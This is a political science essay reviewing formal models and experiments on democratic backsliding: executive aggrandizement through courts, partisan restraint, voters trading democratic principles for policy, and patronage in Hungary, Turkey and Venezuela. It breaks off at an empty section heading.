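Howell, Shepsle and Wolton (2020) argue in *Executive Absolutism* that even an honest and far-sighted court will let an executive accumulate power, although judges have more time and expertise than voters and can refuse a claim of authority outright.

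In the model, the executive claims an amount of authority between zero and one in each period. If the court upholds the claim, it sets a binding precedent, and the executive can always go at least that far in future. If the court rejects the claim, the executive is permanently limited to the most the court has previously allowed. The court wants the executive to have only moderate authority in normal times, but more in a war or natural disaster. Rejecting a claim therefore has a drawback for the court, because the limit also applies in every future emergency.

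The executive can exploit this by asking for less. A smaller claim does less harm, but rejecting it would take away just as much of the court's flexibility. Suppose the court thinks a claim would do 6 units of harm and values keeping its options open at 2 units. It would reject the full claim but accept a quarter of it, which does about 1.5 units of harm. The next claim starts from the new limit, and the court faces the same choice again.

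Howell and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium of their model (a pattern of behaviour that neither side would gain by leaving), the executive's authority grows until it is complete. The court foresees this but never refuses, because the executive never asks for more than the court will accept. Of the models here, theirs is the clearest case where taking authority in small steps changes the outcome, since in ordinary times the same court would strike down a claim to full authority.

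The proof makes the strong assumptions that precedents bind the court forever and that the executive always wants more authority. It also requires some chance, however small, of an emergency so severe that the court would rather grant full authority permanently than stay at the current limit. If the worst possible emergency is milder than that, the executive may stop short of full authority.

Howell and colleagues also tried a softer rule, under which a rejection blocks only claims at least as large as the rejected one. The court still accepted some expansion every time, but they could show that the executive ends up with all authority only if it is very patient or very impatient. Elections help restrain the executive if officeholders are likely enough to lose, because a leader may then prefer a limited office to one that would give a rival full powers. If a court could take back authority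 after granting all of it, the result would no longer hold.

The American presidency is their main example, and they observe that American courts rarely withdraw authority they have recognised. Hungary fits the model less well. Its Constitutional Court kept striking down laws until the government had changed the Court's powers and most of its members, so excessive deference was hardly the problem there. Researchers have done little to test such models. Grillo and colleagues classified 37 empirical papers on backsliding and found only ten about courts, parties and other elites. Three of those ten dealt with aggrandizement alone.

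Voters can face a similar dilemma over emergencies. In a model by Gratton and Lee, only an authoritarian leader can deal with certain crises, such as terrorist attacks. Voters judge from imperfect news reports whether there is a crisis, and a leader in office can censor the news to make the danger look greater. If crises are neither rare nor very common, voters eventually elect an authoritarian and keep him in office longer than they would if they knew the facts.

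### Parties that fear revenge

No constitution can forbid every unfair tactic, so parties must sometimes refrain from using legal ones. *Democracy by Deterrence* (Helmke, Kroeger and Paine, 2021) explains this restraint as a kind of deterrence, in which a governing party leaves the electoral rules alone because its rivals could do the same damage once they were in power.

In the model, two parties have an equal chance of winning office as long as neither tilts the rules. The party in office can tilt them to improve its chance of staying. Each party holds back as long as the other does, but after a single breach, both tilt the rules whenever they can from then on. Restraint lasts only if neither party has too much to gain from tilting the rules and the two can do each other similar damage.

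Another example with invented numbers shows why it matters that the parties stand to gain similar amounts by abandoning restraint. Suppose that either party, when in office, could raise its chance of staying there from 50 to 60 percent. If restraint broke down, each would still govern half the time in the long run. The first party to break restraint would gain a brief advantage, followed by permanent conflict. A patient party would avoid this if the conflict harmed it at all. Now suppose that one party could raise its chance to 80 percent and the other only to 55. If restraint broke down, the stronger party would govern about 69 percent of the time rather than half, so the threat of retaliation would no longer deter it.

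Helmke and colleagues apply this to the United States. American law bars a party from writing statutes that openly target its opponents' supporters, but it permits district boundaries that weaken urban voters, identification rules that burden poorer and minority voters most, and bans on voting by former prisoners. These rules gave neither party much advantage while both drew support from a mix of social groups. As the groups sorted themselves between the parties, the same rules gave Republicans more room to tilt elections and less reason to fear retaliation. Helmke and colleagues support the argument with data from the states but do not claim to have ruled out other explanations.

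Gradualness makes no difference in this model, because a party that cannot retaliate against one large breach cannot retaliate against several small ones either. The legal limits are also fixed in the model, which suits a country whose constitution is hard to amend. In Hungary, whoever won two-thirds of the seats could rewrite those limits, so the first party to win that many and use the power ruthlessly could also take away its rivals' means of retaliation.

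### Alarms that nobody can trust

Miller's *A Republic, If You Can Keep It* (2021), as Grillo and colleagues summarise it, shows how democracy can become less safe when citizens are quicker to protest. In the model, citizens cannot see whether the incumbent is subverting democracy. The opposition gets an imperfect signal of this and can call people onto the streets. If the protest succeeds, the opposition takes office, so its leaders have a motive to raise the alarm even when they have seen nothing wrong.

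The more readily citizens respond to calls for protest, the more tempted the opposition is to raise a false alarm. An incumbent who expects an uprising whether or not he cheats has less reason to avoid cheating. Democracy in this model is stable only when both sides have a fair chance of winning an honest election. An incumbent who is almost sure to lose will cheat to survive. If he is almost sure to win, his opponents call for protest too often because protest is their best route to power, and he responds by subverting democracy more often. Grillo and Prato also find that stronger democratic values can encourage subversion, but in their model this happens because voters are relieved when a leader backs down.

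Miller's result depends on the people who raise the alarm standing to gain office from it. Watchdogs such as newspapers and anti-corruption agencies do not, but citizens may suspect them too. The University of Chicago's *When oversight is contested, citizens are less likely to hold incumbents accountable* describes Gulotty and Luo's work on this problem. An honest watchdog that wants people to believe it may wait for stronger evidence before it criticises anyone, which makes each of its criticisms better founded. But a malicious watchdog does not wait, so a larger share of all criticism then comes from malicious sources.

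This effect can be large. Suppose one watchdog in ten is malicious and attacks the government in every doubtful case. If the honest ones speak up in half of those cases, about 18 percent of the criticism is malicious. If they become so careful that they speak up in only 5 percent of cases, the malicious share rises to 69 percent. Citizens who cannot tell the watchdogs apart would then have some reason to dismiss them all.

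In a better outcome, citizens act on any criticism, so leaders avoid anything that might look suspicious and it hardly matters who is honest. But once citizens have stopped listening to criticism, no single watchdog can restore that outcome by being more careful.

### Acting together

A credible warning may still fail, because one person's protest seldom stops a government. The restrainer in the common framework is a single player who can decide alone, but a population has to act together. In the working-paper version of *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, citizens can remove a ruler only if enough of them rebel, and each sees only a private sign of how the government is doing, such as their own standard of living. A citizen may be quite sure that the government has gone too far and still stay at home, for fear that too few others will join.

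The political scientist Barry Weingast had argued in 1997 that a ruler can abuse one group at a time as long as the other groups stay out of it, and that they often will if they disagree about which acts deserve a response. He thought that a constitution helps by giving everyone the same list of acts to resist. It does not need a separate enforcer if people expect one another to react when the ruler breaks it.

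Fearon's *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (2011) gives elections a similar role. Citizens with different experiences will disagree about whether a government is performing badly. But if the ruler cancels or blatantly rigs a publicly scheduled election, everyone sees it at the same time and knows that others have seen it too. That makes mass protest possible, which gives the ruler a reason to hold the election. Without such a signal, citizens must rely on their own noisy impressions of the government's performance, and they will sometimes have to rebel against rulers who don't deserve it to give rulers a reason to govern well.

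This argument works only if the violation is conspicuous and people agree on the rules. Executive aggrandizement tends to meet neither condition. Orbán's government never cancelled a parliamentary election, so Hungarians never had that signal to protest all at once. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that the defenders of democracy in such countries are often divided over whether there is a threat. Their institutions and habits prepare them for violent takeovers and visible violations, and they disagree about how to interpret changes that look lawful, partly because their interests differ.

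Przeworski is more hopeful that this strategy has limits. In the European Center for Populism Studies' interview *Professor Przeworski*, he argues that people may tolerate small transgressions but not major ones, and that attempts to usurp power eventually meet resistance, as in Poland and Brazil. A leader who takes only small steps can avoid provoking that resistance for a long time, but not every leader has the votes to do so. Poland's government did not, and had to defy its constitutional court openly.

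Even a leader who never provides such a moment still gives his opponents one opportunity if he holds elections on schedule. Millions of people can then vote against him at once, with little effort or risk for each of them, as Hungarians did in April 2026.

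## Do voters trade democratic principles for party and policy?

Elections protect democracy only if enough of a leader's own supporters are willing to vote for someone else. Hugo Chávez, Viktor Orbán and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan all kept winning long after critics began to warn about them. Svolik (2019) argues in *Polarization versus Democracy* that neither a lack of time to see the danger nor indifference to democracy explains why voters kept supporting them. Orbán had governed for two terms, amid loud criticism, by the time Freedom House downgraded Hungary to "Partly Free" in 2019. And in the 2000s, while Chávez was weakening the checks on his power, 70 to 90 percent of Venezuelans told pollsters that democracy was the best system of government, whatever its problems.

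### The price of punishing one's own side

Svolik argues that these voters valued democracy but gave some of it up to get other things they wanted. Chávez offered redistribution, Orbán a Hungary without migrants and Erdoğan a conservative Turkey, but to get these things, supporters had to accept the leader's growing power. Those who objected to it had to vote for an opposition whose policies they disliked. The further apart the two sides are, the more supporters give up by switching, so a leader who deepens his country's divisions can break more rules before his supporters desert him.

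*Democracy in America?* (Graham and Svolik 2020) models how voters weigh policy against democratic principles. A voter's dissatisfaction with a candidate is *α* times the squared distance between the voter's preferred policy and the candidate's, plus *δ* if the candidate violates a democratic principle. All voters dislike violations, and they differ only in the policies they want. Suppose two candidates stand at −0.2 and 0.2 on a left-right scale. If neither violates a principle, everyone to the right of 0 votes for the right-wing candidate. If only the right-wing candidate violates one, the dividing line moves right by *δ* / (2*αD*), where *D* is the distance between the candidates.

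With *α* = 8 and *δ* = 2, the values in Graham and Svolik's illustration, the line moves to 0.31, and the candidate loses even the voters who agree with him exactly. If the candidates are instead at −0.4 and 0.4, the line moves only to 0.16, and he keeps everyone beyond it, even though voters' views on policy and democracy are the same.

In Svolik's model, the voters who desert an incumbent for undermining democracy are those who only mildly preferred him. Svolik therefore expects the defense of democracy to come mostly from centrists. In surveys, strong partisans value democracy at least as much as moderates do, but they have more to lose by switching sides.

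Svolik borrows an older example from the political scientist Robert Dahl. In March 1966, Gallup asked Argentines whether it would be good or bad to ban the Peronists from future elections. The most educated Argentines were the least likely to oppose the ban, although educated people usually express the strongest support for democracy. The most educated also tended to be better off, and the Peronists wanted to redistribute income.

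### Testing the argument with invented candidates

Almost everyone tells pollsters that they support democracy, because saying so requires no sacrifice. A candidate-choice experiment instead asks people to choose between two invented politicians. The researchers randomly assign each politician's party, policies, age and other traits, and have some politicians endorse a violation of democratic principles. These politicians are otherwise the same on average as the rest, so any difference in the votes they receive comes from the violation. Respondents also don't need to know that the researchers are interested in democracy.

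Graham and Svolik ran such an experiment in August and September 2018 with a representative sample of 1,691 American voters. Each voter made 16 choices between candidates for a state legislature, and 11 of these formed the main experiment. In four of the 11, both candidates held bland positions, such as having served on the committee that sets the legislature's schedule. In the other seven, one candidate endorsed a violation of democratic principles, such as closing polling stations in areas that favoured the other party or having the governor ignore unfavourable rulings by judges the other party had appointed. Graham and Svolik chose small violations of a kind that American politicians had already tried, and they avoided loaded words such as "gerrymandering".

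Candidates who endorsed a violation of democratic principles won 38.3 percent of the vote instead of 50 percent. That loss of 11.7 percentage points is nearly a quarter of a candidate's supporters, which would be enough to decide many elections. Graham and Svolik's own summary for The Monkey Cage, a political science blog, understates the loss as 11 percent of the voters who would otherwise have supported the candidate.

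Random assignment also produced some unusual contests, such as those in which the Democrat stood to the right of the Republican. When Graham and Svolik excluded the less realistic contests in stages, the penalty for undemocratic positions shrank.

| Contests included | Loss for the undemocratic candidate (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 11.7 | 10.0 to 13.5 |
| Democrat against Republican | 10.4 | 8.1 to 12.7 |
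| The same, with different policies | 7.3 | 4.3 to 10.4 |
| The same, with the Republican to the right on both policies | 3.5 | −2.6 to 9.5 |

People often quote the last estimate as the share of Americans who would defend democracy against their own interests. It is very imprecise, since the data are compatible with anything from no penalty to one of nearly ten points. The decline down the table fits Svolik's argument, because each restriction makes the two candidates more different. If the true loss is 3.5 points, it would cut a candidate's lead by about seven points. Only 5 percent of U.S. House districts in 2016, and 15 percent in 2018, had a margin that small.

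Voters were also more forgiving of candidates from their own party. When a Democrat ran against a Republican, an undemocratic candidate lost about 13 percent of his supporters from his own party and 34 percent of those from the other party. Part of this gap is unsurprising, because voters who cross party lines have less reason to stay with the candidate. But Graham and Svolik estimated that voters also gave the violation itself about half as much weight when the offender came from their own party. Democrats and Republicans applied this double standard about equally.

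In a primary, voters can reject an undemocratic politician without helping the other party. The penalty was slightly higher when both candidates were from the same party, at 13.3 points. But the voters most eager to punish an undemocratic Republican are Democrats, and most states do not let them vote in the Republican primary.

Among the violations, wanting to prosecute journalists carried the largest penalty, about 16 points, followed by ignoring court rulings at 14. Ruling by executive order, banning rallies and drawing districts for two extra seats each carried a penalty of between 10 and 11 points. A candidate lost more for extramarital affairs or a conviction for underpaying taxes than for any of these. Rule by decree and redistricting are standard tools of executive aggrandizement, so the public was most lenient towards some of the methods that elected leaders use.

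Svolik found a similar pattern in Venezuela. In 2016 he asked Venezuelans to choose between a left-wing candidate who would keep the electoral commission's heavy pro-government bias and a right-wing candidate who would appoint an independent commission. A narrow majority preferred the right-wing candidate. Most left-wing respondents, who had to give up their economic preferences to get an independent commission, chose the candidate who would keep the biased one.

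Graham and Svolik also looked for the effect in a real election. On the eve of a 2017 congressional election in Montana, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a journalist who was questioning him about health care. Most postal voters had already voted, so they served as a comparison group. The assault reduced Gianforte's share among election-day voters by about 3.6 points, with the loss concentrated in politically moderate precincts, and he still won by six points. The result fits the theory, but it is weak evidence about democratic principles because many people would object to a candidate who assaulted anyone.

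### Disapproval without a change of vote

A voter can condemn what a party does and still prefer it to the alternative. Jacob's *Citizens as a democratic safeguard?* measured both reactions in a survey experiment in Poland. Poles firmly disliked attacks on core electoral institutions, even by politicians of their own party, but the attacks did not change how they intended to vote. This was also true of groups that might have reacted more strongly, such as politically educated people and moderate partisans. The result is worse for democracy than Svolik's theory predicts, because the theory expects moderates to be the easiest to move.

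Partisans' support for violating democratic principles also depends on who holds power. Between 2006 and 2021, a regular survey asked Americans whether a president could ever be justified in shutting down Congress. Littvay, McCoy and Simonovits (2024), in *It's Not Just Trump*, found that on average about 11 percent of partisans said yes when the other party held the presidency, compared with about 27 percent when their own party did. They then measured support for 16 violations of democratic principles in 2020, when Donald Trump was president, and in 2021, when Joe Biden was. Republicans' average support fell by 13.6 percentage points and Democrats' rose by 10.6. But Republicans became even more willing to accept candidates who reject election results.

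Littvay and colleagues call this "democratic hypocrisy" and note that researchers have found it in other countries too. It weakens the vertical check because an incumbent's own supporters become less protective of democratic limits once he wins. People on the losing side are more protective, but he has less to fear from them because they already vote against him.

The gap over closing Congress was about 10 points when the president's party controlled both chambers and about 27 when it did not. Littvay and colleagues suggest that gridlock frustrates the president's supporters. However, the gap also tended to widen over a president's time in office, which could have other causes. If they are right about gridlock, a legislature that restrains the executive also makes some voters want to remove that restraint.

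Even so, few people actively want democratic norms violated. Majorities in both surveys rejected every violation except governing by executive order. The Polarization Research Lab surveyed more than 45,000 Americans, and 17.2 percent of Democrats and 21.6 percent of Republicans supported at least one of four violations, according to ScienceBlog's *Americans support democratic norms, elected officials don't*. About 9 percent in each party supported reducing polling stations in areas where the other party was strong. The lab's director, Sean Westwood, sees the real divide as between ordinary Americans and elected officials, because nearly half of elected Republicans said they would be comfortable violating democratic norms. Voters are therefore unlikely to be demanding authoritarian government, but people who oppose closing polling stations may still vote for the party that closes them.

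What voters give up by punishing a politician also depends on what else is on the ballot. Huang, Lovett and Helmke ran candidate-choice experiments in which some people voted in one race and others in several. The total penalty for undemocratic candidates was 11 percent with a single race and 17.9 percent with more than one, and data from the 2022 American midterms fit this pattern. The penalty was probably larger with several races because voters could reject one undemocratic candidate and still support the party in the others. This is usually possible in American elections but harder in parliamentary systems such as Hungary's, where a vote for the governing party's local candidate also helps keep its prime minister in office.

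### Voters who see nothing undemocratic

Svolik assumes that voters recognise a power grab. Some may not, because they hold a majoritarian view of democracy, in which the winner of an election is entitled to carry out the people's wishes and judges should not obstruct him. A voter with this view can support a leader who takes over a court without giving up any democratic principle they hold. Making it easier for such voters to switch parties, for instance by offering a more moderate opposition, would then do little to protect the court.

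Evidence is mixed on whether voters accept backsliding because they equate democracy with majority rule. *Subverting democracy in the name of democracy* (Bor and Mazepus, 2026) cites Grossman and colleagues, who found that many voters regard the actions of popularly elected leaders as inherently democratic. Titelman and colleagues found that British and Spanish citizens endorsed weaker courts or a stronger executive when they heard a majoritarian argument for them. But Kaftan and Gessler found that Germans and Poles objected more to attacks on the liberal parts of democracy than to attacks on majority rule, the opposite of what committed majoritarians would do.

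People can recognise violations in the abstract. One to three weeks before Graham and Svolik's experiment, most of their respondents had rated the practices used in it as undemocratic. In *Voting Against Autocracy*, Svolik (2023) asked Turks to rate practices from 0 (not at all democratic) to 10. Firing state employees who supported the opposition scored 1.3 on average, and a president's refusal to leave office after a narrow defeat scored 2.2. However, Svolik presented these as examples from around the world. A supporter of Erdoğan who condemns a foreign president might still think that Erdoğan had good reasons for doing the same thing.

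The double standard gives another reason for doubt. If voters were only weighing a recognised harm against the policies they wanted, the harm should count equally whichever party caused it. It did not, so Graham and Svolik had to add a separate term to their model. Some voters may have thought the same act less undemocratic when their own side did it. Others may have liked the result, since a redistricting plan that breaks a principle also wins seats for their party. Bor and Mazepus mention that people may also break democratic rules to keep out a party they fear will destroy democracy.

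Leaders encourage such beliefs by presenting their attacks on democracy as a defence of it. Bor and Mazepus tested whether this works. Just before the 2024 presidential election, 3,008 Americans read a news article about a state law that let the secretary of state appoint special election commissioners and order new elections. The article attributed the law to either Democrats or Republicans. Depending on the version, the party's spokesperson declined to comment, claimed a mandate from voters, or said the law was needed to prevent fraud by the other party. Every version also quoted critics of the law.

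People's support for the law was 0.10 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 when their own party had passed it. Claiming a mandate raised support by 0.004 and warning about the other party raised it by 0.01, but neither effect was distinguishable from zero. Only 59 percent of people could identify the argument afterwards, so many had not taken it in.

Bor and Mazepus therefore repeated the test with 2,000 Poles, using a plan to take control of public media, and had anyone who missed the key facts reread the text. Warning about the other party now raised support by 0.04, while claiming a mandate still had no clear effect. The effects were larger among people who liked the governing party, at 0.08 for the warning and 0.06 for the mandate. Support differed by 0.20 depending on whether the plan came from a respondent's favourite or least favourite party.

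These experiments suggest that a leader gains little by adding a democratic argument to a proposal that his critics have already attacked. They are a weaker test of whether voters hold majoritarian beliefs, because someone who already thinks that election winners may do as they please does not need a spokesperson to say so. The American test was also flawed because the question that measured support described the law as one "passed to prevent fraud in elections", so even people who had read no justification from the party were given a democratic purpose just before they answered.

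### The same election twice

Random assignment makes these experiments good evidence that violations lose votes and that party loyalty reduces the loss. They are much less reliable for estimating how large the loss would be in an election. Respondents see the violation in a short list of traits, without a campaign or a leader they admire, and their choice has no consequences. The experiments also usually offer a democratic alternative, whereas real voters may distrust both sides. Because respondents make separate choices between strangers, the experiments cannot show whether people get used to successive violations by the same leader.

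Istanbul's 2019 mayoral election offers a rare comparison because voters chose between the same two main candidates twice in three months. On 31 March the opposition's Ekrem İmamoğlu beat the candidate of Erdoğan's party, the AKP, by 13,729 votes out of almost 8.9 million. The AKP alleged irregularities, and in May the electoral commission annulled the result by seven votes to four. The most serious fault was that some vote-counting committees had chairs who were not civil servants, which broke a minor rule that officials often ignored. The commission let the other local results stand, although the same committees had counted those votes. On 23 June İmamoğlu won the rerun by 806,014 votes.

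Svolik combined the results from each ballot box with surveys to estimate how many people changed their choice between March and June. About 88 percent of the electorate made the same choice both times. Roughly 298,000 people switched from the AKP to İmamoğlu's party, the CHP, and 88,000 switched the other way. About 399,000 people who had abstained in March voted for the CHP in June, while 38,000 who had voted for the CHP in March abstained in June. Each switch between the parties changes the margin by two votes, so switching added about 420,000 votes to İmamoğlu's lead, and the net gain from abstainers added about 361,000. On these figures, only about 7 percent of the people who had voted for the AKP in March switched to the CHP, but switching between the parties accounted for about half of the change in the margin.

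Soon after the rerun, Svolik ran an experiment with a national sample of Turks, who could choose an AKP candidate, an opposition candidate or neither. When the AKP candidate proposed firing government employees who had not voted for the party, his share of the two-party vote fell by 23 points. About half of the supporters he lost abstained rather than back the opposition. The AKP's real share in Istanbul fell by less than five points between March and June. Svolik describes the experimental punishment as about twice the real one, but by these figures it was about five times as large. The experiment and the election involved different violations and different populations. Svolik also suggests that voters find it easier to desert an invented candidate than a party led by Erdoğan, under whom income per person had nearly tripled.

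The experiment also suggests that the most committed democrats may not decide such elections. College graduates reacted less than other people to the AKP candidate's proposal, largely because few of them supported the party to begin with. The candidate lost the most support among less educated voters, who were numerous and more favourable to the AKP. After years of erosion, the people who object most have already left the party, so the result depends on its remaining supporters.

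Researchers disagree about whether Istanbul's voters were defending democracy. *Partisanship Versus Democracy* used a survey taken after the rerun and found that ordinary influences such as party loyalty explained how people voted, while concern for the functioning of democracy did not. This may be true of most voters without contradicting Svolik's result, since a small minority produced the swing. İmamoğlu also campaigned well. *The Pushback Against Populism* (Wuthrich and Ingleby, 2020) emphasises his respect for AKP supporters and his focus on everyday economic problems. In Svolik's model, this would make the parties seem closer together, and so make it easier for AKP voters to punish their own side. Svolik also considered Turkey's currency crisis as an explanation, but calculated that producing the same swing would have taken an economic shock equivalent to a rise in unemployment of 4.6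 percentage points within three months.

Annulling an election was also far more conspicuous than most of what the AKP had done before. In more than 16 years of governing Turkey, the party had prosecuted critical journalists, purged the civil service and moved the country to a presidential system. The 298,000 people who switched away from the AKP in June had all voted for it in March, after those changes.

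## Do prosperity and patronage buy acquiescence?

Voters who put policy ahead of democratic principle often have something concrete in mind, such as a pension, a job or a gas bill. An incumbent can influence them in three ways. The economy may do well while he is in office, which raises his popularity with almost everyone. He may direct benefits to groups whose votes he wants. Or he may make people dependent on him, so that they fear losing a job, a contract or a benefit if they oppose him. The difference matters most in a slump, when popularity based on growth should fade but people who rely on the mayor for work may need the mayor even more.

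### Growth and oil

Turkey's AKP came to power in 2002, the year after a banking crisis had shrunk the economy by almost 6 percent. Output grew by an average of about 5 percent a year over the next decade. The government also widened access to public health care, and in official surveys the share of Turks satisfied with health services rose from about 40 percent in 2003 to 76 percent in 2011. The AKP's vote rose from 34 percent in 2002 to 50 percent in 2011. In 2010, 58 percent of voters approved amendments that enlarged the Constitutional Court. Prosperity was only one reason for that result. The amendments also revised a constitution written under military rule, and some liberals who distrusted Erdoğan voted for them.

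The AKP's rise fits a broader pattern. In *How Do Budget Deficits and Economic Growth Affect Reelection Prospects?*, Brender and Drazen compared a large number of countries and found that growth in income per person helped leaders win re-election only in less developed countries and new democracies. The growth that helped them was over the whole term, rather than in the election year. Low inflation helped leaders only in developed countries. Brender and Drazen did not study whether voters forgave leaders for dismantling checks on their power.

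In Venezuela, the money came from oil. Venezuelan crude sold for about $10 a barrel in 1998 and averaged almost $90 in 2008. From 2003, facing a campaign to recall him, Hugo Chávez spent heavily on "missions", social programmes that brought clinics, literacy classes and subsidised food shops to poor districts. He won the recall vote in 2004 with 59 percent and re-election in 2006 with 63 percent. By official figures, the share of households in poverty fell from about 55 percent in 2003 to about 28 percent in 2008. Measuring from 2003 exaggerates the improvement because a long strike had just paralysed the oil industry, but the improvement was still large.

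Support for a president also depends on who receives the gains from growth. *When growth is not enough*, a study of presidential approval in 18 Latin American countries, found that left-wing presidents benefited from growth when the gains were more equally distributed, while right-wing presidents had higher approval when the gains went mainly to the rich. Chávez's missions sent oil money to the people most likely to vote for him.

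### Benefits for particular voters

Hungary's government cut household prices for gas, electricity and district heating by 10 percent in January 2013 and by another 11 percent that November, so families were paying about a fifth less by the April 2014 election. Suppliers had to print the saving on their bills. Other gains lasted longer. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2022) notes that Orbán raised the minimum wage every year until it passed the subsistence level in 2018, for the first time since 1989. Most Hungarians, including low earners, could rightly feel that their lives had improved since the mid-2010s.

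It is hard to tell whether such benefits win votes, because governments often give them to existing supporters. *Mobilizing Rural Support* (Szabó and Reiff, 2025) avoids this problem by studying a housing subsidy that Hungary introduced in July 2019 for families in shrinking settlements of fewer than 5,000 people. Banks handled the applications, and villages qualified based on their population rather than their politics. The paper compares 3,000 settlements over six elections, the last held three months after the subsidy began.

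Eligibility for the subsidy raised Fidesz's vote share by 1.7 percentage points and turnout by 2.6 points, while the opposition's share did not fall. The subsidy seems to have brought out people who would otherwise have stayed at home, rather than converting opponents. Banks had approved only 1,500 applications nationwide by the election, so most of the effect must have come from people who had not yet received anything.

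A companion programme paid for village roads, clinics and community halls. A minister chose its recipients without publishing criteria, and more money went to places where Fidesz was strong. Each recipient village had to put up a sign at its boundary showing the amount and the government's logo. Eligibility for this programme did not clearly raise Fidesz's share, but it reduced the opposition's by 1.2 points. That estimate is less reliable, because only 122 of the 3,000 settlements were ineligible and could serve as a comparison.

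Before the 2022 election the government spent far more. Scheppele's *How Viktor Orbán Wins* (2022) lists an extra month's pension, an income tax exemption for people under 25, and a freeze on fuel and food prices. In *Programmatic Subsidies and Democratic Backsliding in the EU*, Reiff, Szabó and Pepinsky (2023) put the whole stimulus at 15 percent of GDP, about a third of it in direct payments to individuals. They surveyed 1,023 Hungarians in April 2022 and found no relationship between receiving a subsidy and voting for Fidesz. The survey was probably too small to detect an effect the size of the one in the villages, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

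Reiff and colleagues also used a list experiment, which lets people admit to something without researchers knowing who did. Some Fidesz voters saw a list of four possible reasons for their vote, and others saw the same list with a fifth item about having received a tax refund or the extra pension. Everyone reported only how many reasons had affected them. The difference between the two averages implied that the payments had swayed about 20 percent of Fidesz voters. If all of them had voted for the united opposition instead, the two sides would have finished roughly level.

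However, the estimate was 21 percent among people who had received no subsidy and 18.5 percent among those who had. People who got nothing cannot have voted for Fidesz because they "received" a payment, so some respondents must have answered a looser question, perhaps about whether they approved of the policy. A more telling result is that two-thirds of Hungarians believed the subsidies encouraged people to vote for Fidesz. Sixty percent of Fidesz supporters told Reiff and colleagues that this was appropriate, compared with 17 percent of opposition supporters.

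### Fear of losing what one has

Orbán's public-works scheme replaced much of Hungary's unemployment and welfare support with low-paid public jobs. By 2016 it employed about 223,000 people, or 5 percent of the labour force, according to Scheppele, and local mayors decided who got the work. In Siklósnagyfalu, a village WRAL reported on, 25 people worked all year on about 12 acres of public farmland, far more people than the land needed. In such a village, with hardly any other employer, people who lost the mayor's favour could lose their only wage.

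The political scientists Isabela Mares and Lauren Young, whose findings Scheppele cites, tried to measure the pressure this created. In May 2014, a month after the parliamentary election, their interviewers questioned 1,860 people in 93 small communities in three poor counties, also using list experiments. One added statement described a fear that a relative would lose a public-works job if the respondent voted the wrong way. The others concerned moneylenders who might demand more from disloyal debtors, gifts in return for votes, and favours from the mayor's men. Each of the four applied to 5 to 7 percent of respondents. Mares and Young had picked counties where they expected such practices, so the national figures were probably lower.

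Most of the people under pressure were not opponents. Among those who had voted, 96 percent believed that their ballot was secret, but a mayor can still see who turns up to vote. He therefore has reason to give jobs to known supporters and threaten to take the jobs away if they stay at home. Mares and Young found that people who felt closer to a party were more likely to report threats over work or loans. These voters might have backed Fidesz anyway, but the threats made it riskier for them to abstain when they were disappointed.

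Some local bosses also found a way around the secret ballot. Scheppele describes "chain voting", in which one voter smuggles a blank ballot out of the polling station, a party worker marks it, and the next voter puts it in the box and brings out another blank. The investigative site Átlátszó caught the method on video in 2022.

A working paper by Balázs Reizer and co-authors tried to determine whether Hungary's public works scheme won votes through fear or gratitude. According to the summary in Corvinus University's *Patronized agents*, the scheme won votes for Fidesz nationally and for mayors locally, and a comparison across geographical boundaries indicated that this was due to the threat of losing the work rather than the scheme's popularity. But fear and gratitude can go together. Szombati (2021), in *The Consolidation of Authoritarian Rule in Rural Hungary*, found from fieldwork that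 the scheme calmed anger caused by earlier economic upheaval, while making the poor people whom mayors considered deserving depend personally on those mayors.

Businesses can depend on patronage too. EU development money was about 3 percent of annual GDP in central and eastern Europe, and until 2014 an independent organisation in Hungary controlled what information about it reached Brussels. Aslett and Magistro found that patronage in this spending increased sharply once Fidesz took over that role. From 2010 the government also withdrew state advertising from critical newspapers and broadcasters, then resumed it at many of them after Orbán's friends bought them cheaply.

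A businessman with his own fortune may still turn on his patron. Lajos Simicska grew rich as Orbán's ally, then broke with him and used his media companies to campaign against him before the 2018 election. After Fidesz won, Simicska handed the companies to Orbán loyalists.

Venezuela's government punished opponents more openly. After millions of people signed the petition to recall Chávez, a pro-Chávez legislator published their names, so officials could look up who had signed. The economist Chang-Tai Hsieh and colleagues matched the names to household surveys and found that identified opponents' earnings fell by about 5 percent and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points. Anyone who heard about this had a reason not to sign the next petition.

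### Do good times make voters more tolerant?

Voters may stay with a leader who delivers growth or services because they mind his violations of democratic rules less, or because they mind just as much but like him enough to vote for him anyway. Frederiksen's *Does Competence Make Citizens Tolerate Undemocratic Behavior?* (2022) tested these explanations with invented candidates in five countries. Respondents favoured competent candidates and penalised undemocratic behaviour, but they penalised it as much in competent candidates as in incompetent ones. Brailey, Hepplewhite and Moser reproduced the results and found that they held under other statistical specifications.

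If a violation takes 10 percentage points off any candidate's vote, a mediocre incumbent with 55 percent would fall to 45 and lose, while a successful one with 62 percent would fall to 52 and win. An economic boom may therefore protect a leader without changing anyone's view of democracy, and when the boom ends, he may lose voters who had disapproved of the violation all along.

Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2023), in *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes*, studied how much money people would want in exchange for democracy by having participants in Brazil, France and the United States choose between imaginary societies with different incomes and institutions. They concluded that a leader was very unlikely to win a majority against democracy by offering more income.

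Their later experiment, reported in *The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World* (2026), gave less uniform results across eight countries, most with about 2,000 respondents. Free elections raised the chance that someone would choose a society by more than 25 percentage points in Argentina, Mexico and the United States, but by at most 10 points in urban China and India. The average American would give up free elections only for extra income worth two to three times the country's average, while the average Chinese respondent would do so for a quarter to a third of China's. (The paper's abstract and introduction give different multiples.) The extra income required also rose with income, because an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has plenty.

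The low figure for India conflicts with *Are People Willing to Trade Away Democracy for Desirable Outcomes?*, which reports that people in six countries, including India, consistently prioritized a safe country with free elections. The two experiments offered different options, which may partly explain the disagreement.

Most modern incumbents also don't ask voters to give up free elections. A similar experiment in seven countries in 2024, including Hungary, Poland and Israel, measured how large a raise people would want in exchange for each of several democratic principles. Most people would have given up free elections only if their income more than doubled. But in most of the countries they would have given up the freedom to demonstrate for a raise of about 30 percent, and in many a majority would have given up other checks for fairly small raises, especially one at a time. No government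 has offered its citizens a raise close to 30 percent in exchange for accepting a law on protests. Still, the ranking suggests that a leader who keeps holding elections but weakens the courts and the press is taking the parts of democracy that people would give up for the smallest raise.

### When the money runs out

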